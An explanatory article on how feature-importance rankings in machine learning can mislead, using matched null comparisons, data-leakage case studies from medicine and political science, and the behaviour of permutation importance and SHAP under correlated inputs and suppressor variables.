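| Situation | Expected known genes in top 20 | Probability of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 genes, all sets of 20 equally likely | 1 | 0.0024 |
| Genes in groups of five that rank together | 1 | 0.19 |
| Top 20 drawn only from the 400 most active genes | 2.5 | 0.09 |
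| Best of 200 independent comparisons | 1 in each | 0.38 |

Correlated genes cause the problem in the second row. Suppose the 2,000 genes form 400 groups of five that always rise and fall together, and that biologists have listed the known genes by pathway, so that they make up 20 complete groups. If the genes in a group also get similar importance scores, the top 20 consists of four groups. There is a 19% probability that at least one of these is a known group by chance, which gives at least five matches. Genes in real groups are less tightly correlated, so the true probability usually lies between those in the first two rows. The expected number of matches stays at one throughout, so comparing with the average doesn't reveal the problem.

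The third row is for a model that favours highly active genes, perhaps because their measurements are less noisy. Biologists have also studied these genes more, so in this example 50 of the 100 known genes are among the 400 most active. A ranking drawn at random from those 400 includes five or more known genes 9% of the time, even though it contains no information about the disease.

Unreported searches can be just as damaging. An analyst who tries five attribution methods, four cut-offs such as the top 10 or top 50, and ten published gene lists makes 200 comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would reach a probability of 0.0024 by luck 38% of the time. In practice the comparisons overlap, so the figure is lower, but a reader who sees only the best one cannot correct for the rest.

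The choice of background also affects how surprising the matches look. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 genes in the human genome are known to matter, and the model picks 20 genes. An analyst who uses the whole genome as the background expects only 0.2 matches by chance, so five look like a one-in-a-million event. But the model could only choose among the 2,000 genes in the dataset, which people may have selected partly because they were already interesting.

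A matched null deals with these problems by replacing the random ranking with a fairer comparison. It keeps the properties that could produce a match for uninteresting reasons and randomises only the link in question. For the gene list, it works like this:

1. Fix the ranking procedure, the list of known genes and the cut-off before counting any matches.
2. Replace each known gene with a random gene of similar activity and variability. If the known genes come in correlated groups, replace whole groups with similar groups.
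3. Count how many of the replacements are in the top 20.
4. Repeat this 999 times. If $b$ of the random lists have at least five matches, the probability is $(b+1)/1{,}000$.

In the example with groups of five, this would give about 0.19, the correct answer, because the random lists contain groups as well.

Shuffling the labels gives a different matched null. The analyst randomly reassigns the outcomes among the patients, then retrains the model from scratch and ranks the genes again. This removes the genes' link to the disease but preserves their correlations with one another. It also accounts for the unreported search if the analyst repeats all 200 comparisons after each shuffle and keeps the best one, as in the original analysis. The method takes a lot of compute for large models because every shuffle requires new training runs.

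Beating the shuffled-label null shows that the match depends on the outcome, but a model could pass that test by learning which genes are active together without learning which ones matter. The similar-gene null can detect this failure because it tests whether the model picks the known genes over others that look much like them. The rewired networks in the simulated-cell study worked on the same principle, and a match that had looked convincing against random targets did not hold up against them.

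Neither the shuffled-label null nor the similar-gene null detects when a known gene was used to define the label. For example, the PAM50 test divides breast cancers into subtypes based on the activity of 50 genes. A model trained to predict the PAM50 subtype from gene activity will rank many of those genes highly, and the match will easily beat both nulls, but the model will only have recovered the definition of its label.

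## Data leakage behind top-ranked features

A leaked column predicts the label in the collected data, so a ranking can beat a random control even when its top feature comes from leakage. The problem is common. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, based on published reviews. An earlier preprint gave 329. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields. The true number is probably higher, because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. But the count doesn't measure how often leakage occurs, and it depends on which fields have been reviewed. A single review in law contributed 156 of the 648 papers.

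### Eight types of leakage and their effect on a ranking

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relation between inputs and label that comes from how the data was collected, sampled or processed, so their definition includes many shortcuts. They studied accuracy, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each error works.

| Type | Example | Likely effect on the ranking |
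|---|---|---|
| No test set | Testing a model on its own training data | Columns that helped the model memorise noise keep their rank, because nothing exposes them |
| Joint preprocessing | Filling in missing values using training and test rows together | Columns with many gaps rise if the filling-in used the label |
| Joint feature selection | Choosing columns by their correlation with the label in all rows | Lucky columns take the top places |
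| Duplicates | The same record in the training and test sets | Columns that identify single records rise, if the score uses test data |
| Illegitimate features | A blood-pressure drug as an input for predicting hypertension | The leaked column comes first and starves the others |
| Temporal leakage | Training on later years than the test years | Columns that mark the period rise |
| Dependent samples | Images of one patient in both sets | Stable traits of a person rise |
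| Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases out of an autism study | Features that separate only the clear cases rise |

Some of these errors change the model, while others mainly change its evaluation. If a record appears in both the training and test sets, deleting the test copy does not change the trained model or its SHAP values for any given patient. Only the measured accuracy falls. The feature ranking may still be sound, but readers have lost their main reason to believe it. But if the researchers used the inflated accuracy to choose between models, they will have favoured one that memorises records.

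The errors also differ in how much they reveal about the labels. Centring a column on its average over all rows reveals almost nothing about any one label, while filling in missing values can reveal it almost completely, as happened in research on civil war.

### Missing values filled in with the answer

Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil war that tested their predictions on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four contained leakage that nobody could have found by reading the papers alone. Those four were also the only ones that claimed complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression.

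One of the four, by Muchlinski and colleagues, reported an AUROC of 0.94 for a random forest. More than 95% of the values in its test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 columns had no test values. The researchers filled the gaps with a program whose inputs included the outcome for both the training and test rows. The program learned from the training data how each column differed between war and peace, then used the test labels to fill in matching values.

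The share of agricultural exports in a country's economy had the highest tree gain in the forest. In the original data, its values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the values the program filled in formed two completely separate groups. This error favoured the forest over logistic regression, because a tree can isolate a narrow range of values with two splits, while logistic regression can't do so with only one coefficient per column. Someone who saw only the ranking would have found a plausible economic explanation for civil war.

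When Kapoor and Narayanan filled in the missing values without using the test data, the forest's AUROC fell from 0.95 in their reproduction to 0.64, and the best of three logistic regressions reached 0.68. The corrected figures are rough, since the test data contained only 19 outbreaks of war and still consisted mostly of filled-in values. The same leak affected another of the four papers, where correcting it lowered the AUROC of gradient-boosted trees from 0.94 to 0.81, level with the best of the older logistic regressions.

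To isolate the effect, Kapoor and Narayanan simulated 1,000 cases of each class with a single input, normally distributed and on average one standard deviation higher in one class. The best possible rule classifies about 69% of such cases correctly. They then deleted some of the input values at random and filled them in with the same program. The more values they deleted, the more accurate the model appeared.

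### A virus that nobody detected

In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that the microbes in tumours and blood could identify types of cancer. They counted stretches of sequenced DNA, called reads, from 1,993 genera of microbes in 17,625 samples. They then trained classifiers on the counts, and most of the classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because some of the genera important to the classifiers made no medical sense, including ocean and extreme-environment microbes that nobody had reported in humans. Gihawi and colleagues didn't think this alone invalidated the results, but it led them to re-analyse the data, and they found two major errors.

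The first problem was that most of the DNA identified as bacterial was human. Many published bacterial genomes contain bits of human DNA by mistake, and the original study had matched its reads against such genomes without including the human genome. In 156 bladder cancer samples, the original data had an average of 560,000 reads for *Streptococcus*, compared with 36 in the re-analysis.

The second error turned meaningless columns into top features. Poore and colleagues had normalised the counts to remove differences between batches of samples, but a classifier could identify the cancer type from the normalised values. The clearest case is the virus *Hepandensovirus*. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from it, and that sample had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower.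 A single cut-off could therefore find 90% of these cancers with very few false alarms. The virus had the highest weight in one classifier for this cancer.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested how well a classifier could do using only such marks. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, so the raw table contained no information. They then replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original code. Across 32 types of cancer, the median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90. For 14 of the 32 types, the classifier did at least as well as the original one.

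They could not identify the exact step that went wrong. They suspect supervised normalisation, in which the program receives the cancer type so that it won't remove real differences between cancers. Austin and Korem offered a more innocent explanation, that a reasonable transformation can turn zeros into values associated with a disease. A common formula shows how:

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{count}+0.5}{\text{total reads}+1}\times 10^6\right)$$

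With this formula, a count of zero becomes 9.0 in a sample with 1,000 reads and 5.6 in a sample with 10,000. If one type of cancer usually yields more reads, its zeros will usually become lower values than those of other types, even though nobody has used the cancer-type labels. Salzberg (2025) objected in *Reply to Austin and Korem* that the re-analysis rested on two specific errors, never on this pattern alone. Which explanation is right matters for whether the classifiers would work on new samples, but it hardly matters for the ranking, because either way the top feature is named after a virus that was absent from almost every sample.

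The original study was retracted in 2024 and a follow-up paper on survival and drug response in 2025, according to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* reports that at least a dozen other studies had used the same data. It re-analysed 5,734 samples and found counts that were often more than 1,000 times too high. The original researchers defended their findings in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, pointing to a validation in an independent group of patients. *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* reports that they also argue their later work has dealt with the criticisms. The retracted rankings are not evidence that tumours have characteristic microbes, though some may well have them.

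### Blood-pressure drugs that predict high blood pressure

A leak can also come from accurate data. In *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (2018), Ye and colleagues trained boosted trees on health records from Maine to predict who would get a first diagnosis of hypertension within a year. They developed the model on 823,627 people and tested it on 680,810 people from the following year, where it reached an AUROC of 0.870. In the group with the highest risk scores, 51% got the diagnosis, compared with 1.2% in the lowest. The abstract highlights diabetes, lipid disorders, cardiovascular disease and mental illness, all of which sound plausible.

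Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, checked the full feature ranking in an appendix and found that five of the top six features were common drugs for hypertension. The model may have been identifying people who already had hypertension but whose records lacked the diagnosis. A doctor could infer this from the prescriptions without a model.

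This leak is hard to detect from dates because a prescription can be recorded well before the diagnosis. The problem is the label, which marks people as newly ill when only the entry in the record is new. Testing on the following year didn't reveal the leak, presumably because those records had the same gaps. Some of these drugs also treat heart failure, so a prescription doesn't always mean a missed diagnosis. The critique could not establish how much the leak raised accuracy.

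Two other studies suggest what a ranking with less leakage looks like. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* followed 13,519 men without hypertension and defined the outcome by new prescriptions of these drugs. Its AUROC was about 0.77, and the leading features were age, use of health care and body mass index. *Predicting new cases of hypertension in Swedish primary care* used diagnoses from the three years before the first record of hypertension, again with boosted trees. Its AUROC was about 0.75, and the leading features were abnormal blood lipids and obesity. The gap between these scores and 0.870 doesn't measure the effect of the leak, because the populations and time spans differ, and the Swedish study matched patients on age and sex, which removed two easy predictors.

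### X-ray labels and shoulders

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their training data usually combined positive images from one source with negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset. It had 408 positive images, mostly from publication figures and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. A network trained on this dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its performance on images from Spain.

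Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, and the image borders. To check whether the network used the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This moved the predictions in the expected direction, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

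The researchers also considered other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models lost just as much, so the network's size didn't explain it. Counting only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 didn't eliminate the drop either. Training on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, and testing on the original dataset led to a similar loss.

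The networks may have learned some real signs of disease. A second kind of network, trained to make negative images look positive, added cloudiness to the lungs but also changed the letters and borders. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real disease accounted for only a minority of the original networks' performance. Some of the performance that remained on the Spanish images may come from shortcuts that both datasets share, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam.

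### Billing codes from after death

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Hospitals assign diagnostic codes for billing, can revise them during the stay, and finalise them only after discharge. The researchers trained three models on these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions in the widely used MIMIC-IV medical database. All three had AUROCs of about 0.97, higher than those of published models that also had laboratory values, medications and other records.

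In the boosted trees, a do-not-resuscitate order ranked first, acute respiratory failure second and palliative care fourth. Other heavily weighted codes included brain death and cardiac arrest. Superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that doctors record such a minor problem only when a patient is doing well.

Respiratory failure shows how such a leak can look like a rediscovery. It is a real cause of death, and any specialist would expect it to rank near the top. If a patient arrived with it, doctors knew about it in time to make a prediction, but if it developed in the patient's last hours, the code reveals the outcome. The database stores only the final codes, so the column doesn't show when a patient's respiratory failure began.

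Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an event within the same hospital stay, 37 used that stay's codes as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against it. The review started from the most cited papers, so it doesn't describe the whole literature, but it shows that the error is common in work other researchers rely on.

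### Top features selected from noise

Leakage can produce a convincing ranking even when every column is random. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard example in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. There are 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 columns of random numbers unrelated to the classes, so every classifier has a true error of 50%. An analyst keeps the 100 columns that correlate most strongly with the class across all 50 samples, including those later used for testing. The analyst then runs cross-validation, which divides the samples into parts called folds and tests on each fold a model trained on the others. A classifier that copies the class of the most similar training sample has an average cross-validation error of 3%.

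In 50 samples, the correlation between a random column and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. With 5,000 columns, the top 100 will all have correlations above about 0.33 in absolute value, and the strongest will be near 0.5. In a typical selected column, the two class averages are about three quarters of a standard deviation apart. If the analyst flips the signs of some columns so that all the differences point the same way, then adds the 100 columns together, the difference between the class averages grows to about 75. The random variation within a class grows only to about 9, so the classes hardly overlap.

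The held-out samples show the same differences because the analyst also used them to select the columns, but new samples would not. If the analyst selects the columns again within each round of cross-validation, using only the training folds, the error returns to about 50%.

Selecting features inside the folds can also mislead, because the lists from different rounds look consistent. With five folds, any two training sets have 40 samples each and share 30 of them. Their top-100 lists will have roughly 30 columns in common, while independent lists would share about 2. Someone could easily take those 30 columns for stable findings. Selecting on all the data is a widespread mistake. A genomics review included in the list on Princeton University's site found it in 23 of 41 papers.

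### Plausible features and strong features

Leaked columns often make sense as top features because they are usually treatments, symptoms or measurements of the outcome, and specialists know these links best. People tend to trust a ranking when its top features make sense, so prior knowledge is worst at exposing leaks of this kind. In the microbiome study, Gihawi and colleagues became suspicious because of the strange genera. The count for *Streptococcus* was thousands of times too high, but it would have worried nobody because it is a familiar human bacterium.

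The most plausible leak is a measurement that defines the label. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* describes many models that predict kidney disease from the laboratory values doctors use to diagnose it. These values should rank at the top, but only because they define the disease, as in the earlier example of breast cancer subtypes. *Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* acknowledges that blood pressure was both an input and part of the outcome. The researchers tried to reduce this overlap by adding other inputs and testing on independent data, but neither step removes it if the new data define the outcome in the same way.

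But a very strong feature can also be legitimate. The last of the four civil-war papers, by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, predicted whether a country was at war in a given year. Its inputs included other researchers' counts of the wars in progress, which leak the answer. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed such columns, they tried a rule that repeats the previous year's outcome. It was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 86.1% for always predicting peace, and none of the corrected models beat it. The previous year's outcome is known when the prediction is made, and it predicts well because wars tend to last. It would be of little use for predicting when a new war starts, so how interesting a strong feature is depends on the claim being made.

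Legitimate and leaked features can both look strong in the same table. In Ramadan and colleagues' logistic regression, a ruptured abdominal aneurysm multiplied the odds of death by about 31 and palliative care by about 98. Doctors often know about the aneurysm when the patient arrives. The two codes differ in when somebody learned the information, which readers can't infer from the size or plausibility of the effects.

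### Checks on existing data

Several checks can expose leaks that arise during processing, though Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues write that no statistical method can point out leakage. Their claim is true of columns like the billing codes, whose values are accurate but arrive too late. The checks below are in the order an analyst would run them, and the entries are judgements about how each would have worked in the cases above.

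| Check | Would probably have exposed | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| When each column was recorded | Billing codes | Blood-pressure drugs, X-ray letters, selection from noise |
| One-feature models | Civil-war imputation, microbiome | X-ray letters, selection from noise |
| Removal and retraining | Blood-pressure drugs, if all are removed together | Microbiome, where many columns carried the mark |
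| Shuffled labels | Civil-war imputation, selection from noise | Blood-pressure drugs, X-ray letters, billing codes |
| Irrelevant control features | Civil-war imputation, microbiome, X-ray borders | Blood-pressure drugs, billing codes |
| Selection and processing inside each fold | Civil-war imputation, selection from noise | Blood-pressure drugs, X-ray letters, billing codes |
| Splits by patient, site and time | X-ray letters | Blood-pressure drugs, billing codes |

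The first check, which requires no model, is to fix the moment of prediction and confirm that every column's value was in the system by then. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the record system stored a value, because other dates can mislead. For example, hospitals mark some diagnoses as present on admission, but they add the mark after assigning the code. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* also warns that diagnostic codes have no timestamps. Comparing the processed values with the raw ones helps too, and would have exposed the virus immediately. For tables with hundreds of columns, Kapoor and Narayanan allow one justification to cover a whole group of columns.

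Next, the analyst fits a separate model to each column and lists the results. A column that predicts almost perfectly on its own needs an explanation, but there may be a legitimate one, such as a war that continued from last year. A rare leak can have little effect on the AUROC, so the list should also show how often the outcome occurs among people who have the feature. Suppose 5% of people will get a diagnosis, and 5% of that group take a certain drug, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. The drug's AUROC is only 0.52, but 72% of the people who take it get the diagnosis.

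Removing a suspicious column and retraining shows how much the result depends on it. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues did this with a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would need intensive care. Mechanical ventilation was one of the inputs, although it usually starts only after admission to intensive care. Without it, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Removing a real cause would also lower performance, so a large drop doesn't prove leakage. The drop may be small despite leakage if another leaked column contains much of the same information, so related columns should be removed as a group. Drops also look small when accuracy is close to 100%. In the model by Kaufman and colleagues, removing the leaked columns lowered accuracy only from 99.0% to 97.4%, but the error rate more than doubled.

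Shuffling the labels, used earlier to test matches with known genes, can also reveal leakage if the analyst then repeats every step, including imputation, normalisation and feature selection. Without leakage, the model should do no better than chance. In the textbook example, the error would stay near 3% with shuffled classes, so the original 3% is not evidence that the model can predict the classes. The same test could help settle the dispute about the microbiome data. If the classifiers still worked after researchers shuffled the cancer types and normalised the counts again, the normalisation must have used the label. If they failed, the original classifiers used information from the samples, such as the total number of reads.

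How the analyst shuffles the labels also matters. When patients with several rows appear in both the training and test sets, shuffling labels by patient, so that all of a person's rows share one label, exposes the overlap, because a model that recognises the person will still predict the shuffled label. Shuffling labels row by row hides this problem. No form of shuffling detects a leaked column such as a billing code, because shuffling breaks its link to the outcome along with those of all the other columns.

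Control features are columns that the analyst knows to be irrelevant. To test an imputation step, one can add random columns with the same pattern of gaps as the real ones. If they rise in the ranking, the imputation has used the label. Gihawi and colleagues' table of zeros worked on this principle. For images, a network that sees only the borders of an X-ray should fail to detect a lung disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more specific test, in which each network looks for one shortcut. These networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of a popular COVID-19 dataset, but none in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. Such a test covers only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. In DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish data, the positive images came from a collection with the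 same name as one of those three, but the negatives came from elsewhere, and their networks still found shortcuts.

Cross-validation should then repeat every step that learns from the data, using only the training folds. These steps include filling in missing values, choosing columns, adding copies of rare cases and tuning the model's settings. Repeating them this way prevents the errors in the second and third rows of the first table, but it does not remove leakage from a column that already contains the answer, because the answer is there in every fold.

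Finally, the analyst splits the data so that the test matches the conditions in which the model is claimed to work. All rows from one patient go on the same side of the split, whole hospitals stay out of training, and the test years follow the training years. Splitting by hospital catches columns such as patient numbers, which can reveal that someone was treated at a cancer hospital. In the civil-war data, even after the other corrections, splitting by time lowered the AUROC of the boosted trees further, from 0.81 to 0.75, while the best logistic regression hardly changed. But Ramadan and colleagues had already split their billing codes by date and kept patients separate, and the AUROC was still 0.97. A leak that arises from routine practice is present in every year and often in every hospital, so even a test on an independent cohort can repeat it.

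## Importance rankings when inputs are correlated

A feature that is free of leakage can still rank at the top because it is correlated with another column. Hospital tables contain many columns that rise and fall together, such as weight and waist size. If one column in such a pair matters for the outcome and the other is merely correlated with it, a ranking may place either one higher, split the importance between them, or put both near the bottom.

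An example with two inputs shows this. Let the outcome be $y=x_1+\text{noise}$, and let $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.95 with $x_1$ but no effect on the outcome. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, and the noise is unrelated to either. Suppose a model has learned the correct rule, $f=x_1$.

### Two scores for one feature

Permuting $x_1$ gives each patient someone else's value, $x_1'$, and the squared error rises by

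$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1-x_1')^2\big]=1+1=2$$

Dropping $x_1$ and refitting leads to a much smaller rise. The new model predicts $0.95x_2$, and its error is higher by $1-0.95^2=0.0975$.

Both figures are right, but they measure different things. The first is how much the model's error would rise if a hospital's laboratory mixed up the samples for $x_1$ and the model kept using the results. Half of that rise comes from losing the correct value and half from using a wrong one. The second is how much the error would rise if the hospital stopped measuring $x_1$ and retrained the model. This rise would be small because $x_2$ is a good substitute.

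| Correlation of the twins | Permute $x_1$ | Drop $x_1$ and refit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.0975 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.0199 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe marginal and conditional importance as two ends of a scale and argue that the choice between them depends on the research question. A company that can use only one of two new screening tests should pick the one that better predicts the disease by itself. If doctors already use an established test and want to add one of the new ones, they should pick the one that improves prediction more when combined with the established test.

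So far the irrelevant twin has scored zero, but only because the model was correct. Other models predict nearly as well:

| Model | Extra error on real data | Permute $x_1$ | Permute $x_2$ | Permute both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ | 0.025 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.95 |
| $0.95x_2$ | 0.0975 | 0 | 1.805 | 1.805 |

If the noise has variance one, a test set of 160 patients is too small to reliably distinguish the first two models, because the difference of 0.025 is about as large as its standard error. The seed may then affect which model a training run produces.

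According to *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025), a tree typically picks one of several correlated features for an early split, which inflates that feature's gain and deflates the others'. The paper's remedy fits a penalised regression to the splits of each tree and the original columns. On twelve real datasets, models that used only the features selected this way predicted about 10% better on average than models that used features selected by competing scores. But a model that kept the wrong one of two correlated features would predict almost as well as a model that kept the right one, so better prediction is weak evidence that the method selects the right features.

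### Inputs that cannot exist

Permutation also creates patients unlike any in the data. In the twin example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 1 in fewer than 0.2% of real patients, but in 48% of patients after permutation. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Permuting pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

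This does no harm if the model equals $x_1$ everywhere, but training constrains a model only where there are data. Suppose a network has learned $x_1+(x_1-x_2)^2$. On real patients, the extra term raises the squared error by only 0.03. Permuting $x_2$ raises it by about 12, six times the score of $x_1$ in the correct model, although $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome.

Hooker and Mentch found a milder form of this in trained models. They simulated ten features, gave the first five the same true effect, and set the correlation between the first two to 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. A linear model ranked them correctly. A simpler case with only two correlated features, one of them irrelevant, showed why. Where there was no data, each tree based its prediction on training examples from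 one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it had split on, so the forest's output also changed with the irrelevant feature. Neural networks' predictions in that region varied widely from one network to the next, which also inflated the importance scores.

Less flexible models are at risk too. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to Boston house prices, which average about 22.5 in the dataset's units. The model explained about 92% of the variation in the test data. But for one house priced at 8.8, the SHAP value of the property tax was 448, and one of the predictions used to calculate it was −1,000. SHAP had combined this house's values with those of very different houses.

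### How SHAP divides credit between twins

Two versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in the features that are still unknown. Marginal SHAP, also called interventional, takes their values from random patients. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, takes them from patients who match on the features already known. For a patient with $x_1=x_2=1$ and the correct model $f=x_1$, the contributions are:

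| Order | Marginal, $x_1$ | Marginal, $x_2$ | Conditional, $x_1$ | Conditional, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ first | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| SHAP value | 1 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.475 |

The expected prediction rises to 0.95 once we know that $x_2=1$, because patients with $x_2=1$ usually have a high $x_1$ too. Conditional SHAP therefore gives almost half of the credit to $x_2$, which the model does not use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in a linear model of five-year mortality fitted to US health survey data. The model did not include body mass index, but body mass index still received conditional SHAP values because it was correlated with the model's inputs.

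Researchers disagree about which version is right, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the two positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that conditional values confuse association with causation, and recommended marginal values for almost every use. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for managing financial risk, because marginal values depend on predictions for cases that never occur. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) agrees with the first group about a case much like the twins, and calls it misleading to credit the unused feature.

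That credit can also be useful. A lender's model may have no column for race, yet its output may still depend on race through the applicant's neighbourhood. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that conditional values can pick up such indirect influence. But it finds serious problems with both conditional and marginal values, because the former require a further model of how the features relate to each other and the latter require predictions for inputs outside the data.

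Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They ran one experiment for each purpose.

- For loans, they trained a model to predict default and imagined applicants who wanted a lower predicted risk. Each applicant's top-ranked features were set to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.
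- For biology, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from each correlated group, learned to predict it. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

The loan experiment was bound to favour marginal values because they were judged against the model itself. The gene experiment is more informative because the correct answer didn't depend on the model. When the sparse model had picked a gene correlated with the true one, conditional SHAP could assign some importance to the true gene. But marginal SHAP worked about as well when a different penalty made the model spread its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP values took six hours.

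*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) rejects the division between values that are true to the model and values that are true to the data, and argues that conditional Shapley values are true to both. That claim is too strong if "the data" means the relation between features and outcome, because conditional and marginal values both average the model's output.

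For claims that a model rediscovered a known feature, marginal SHAP is better evidence that the model relies on it, because conditional SHAP can assign importance to a feature the model never uses. Someone looking for candidates to test in the laboratory may prefer conditional SHAP, because marginal SHAP assigns no importance to the true cause if the model used a closely correlated feature instead.

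### Suppressors

A model can also have a good reason to rely heavily on a feature that says nothing about the outcome by itself. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple case. The outcome is a signal $z$, equal to 1 or −1. The first input is the signal plus a disturbance, $x_1=z+\eta$, and the second is the disturbance alone, $x_2=\eta$. The best model subtracts one from the other:

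$$f=x_1-x_2=z+\eta-\eta=z$$

A model can predict perfectly while giving $x_1$ and $x_2$ weights of the same size, even though $x_2$ is independent of the outcome. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor. In a noisier version of the example, the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked inputs doesn't rule out suppressors.

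*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how an input could rank highly even though the outcome doesn't depend on it. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A model would then use age to adjust a patient's blood pressure for what is normal at that age. Age could rank highly as a result, and a doctor who expected age to matter would take this as confirmation.

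Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Input gradients, integrated gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP all fail this standard because they assign importance to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such scores can't reliably support scientific discovery. The scores still describe the model correctly, since changing $x_2$ alone would change its output. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes this kind of importance from a relation to the outcome.

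The proposed standard is too strict for interactions, however. It would reject both the drug and the gene variant in the earlier example, although together they determine recovery. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that interactions need further work. Comparing several quantities is more informative, as this table for the correct models shows:

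| Feature | Covariance with outcome | Permute | Drop and refit | Strongest correlation with another input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin $x_2$ | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Suppressor, disturbance of variance one | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Drug | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The refitted model for the suppressor is linear. Dropping the suppressor and refitting gives it credit too, because it adds a lot to the other input. The suppressor and the drug differ mainly in the last column, because a suppressor must be related to another input to correct it, while two interacting features can be independent.

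Some methods give a suppressor no credit. One method for linear models scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which is 0 for the suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this method to non-linear models by applying it to a linear approximation around each case. In tests with planted features, the extended method gave less credit to irrelevant inputs than competing methods did. But the linear version makes the twin problem worse. The covariance of $x_2$ with $f=x_1$ is 0.95, so the unused twin would get nearly the same score as the feature that matters. The linear version would also give the drug and the gene variant scores of zero.

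It is less clear how much suppressors distort rankings in practice. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of each, where it could act as a suppressor, and in the third it appeared on none. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it was uninformative. But five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test pictures whichever version the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark in a picture explained more than 45% of the variation in attribution scores, compared with at most 3% for whether it had been informative in training.

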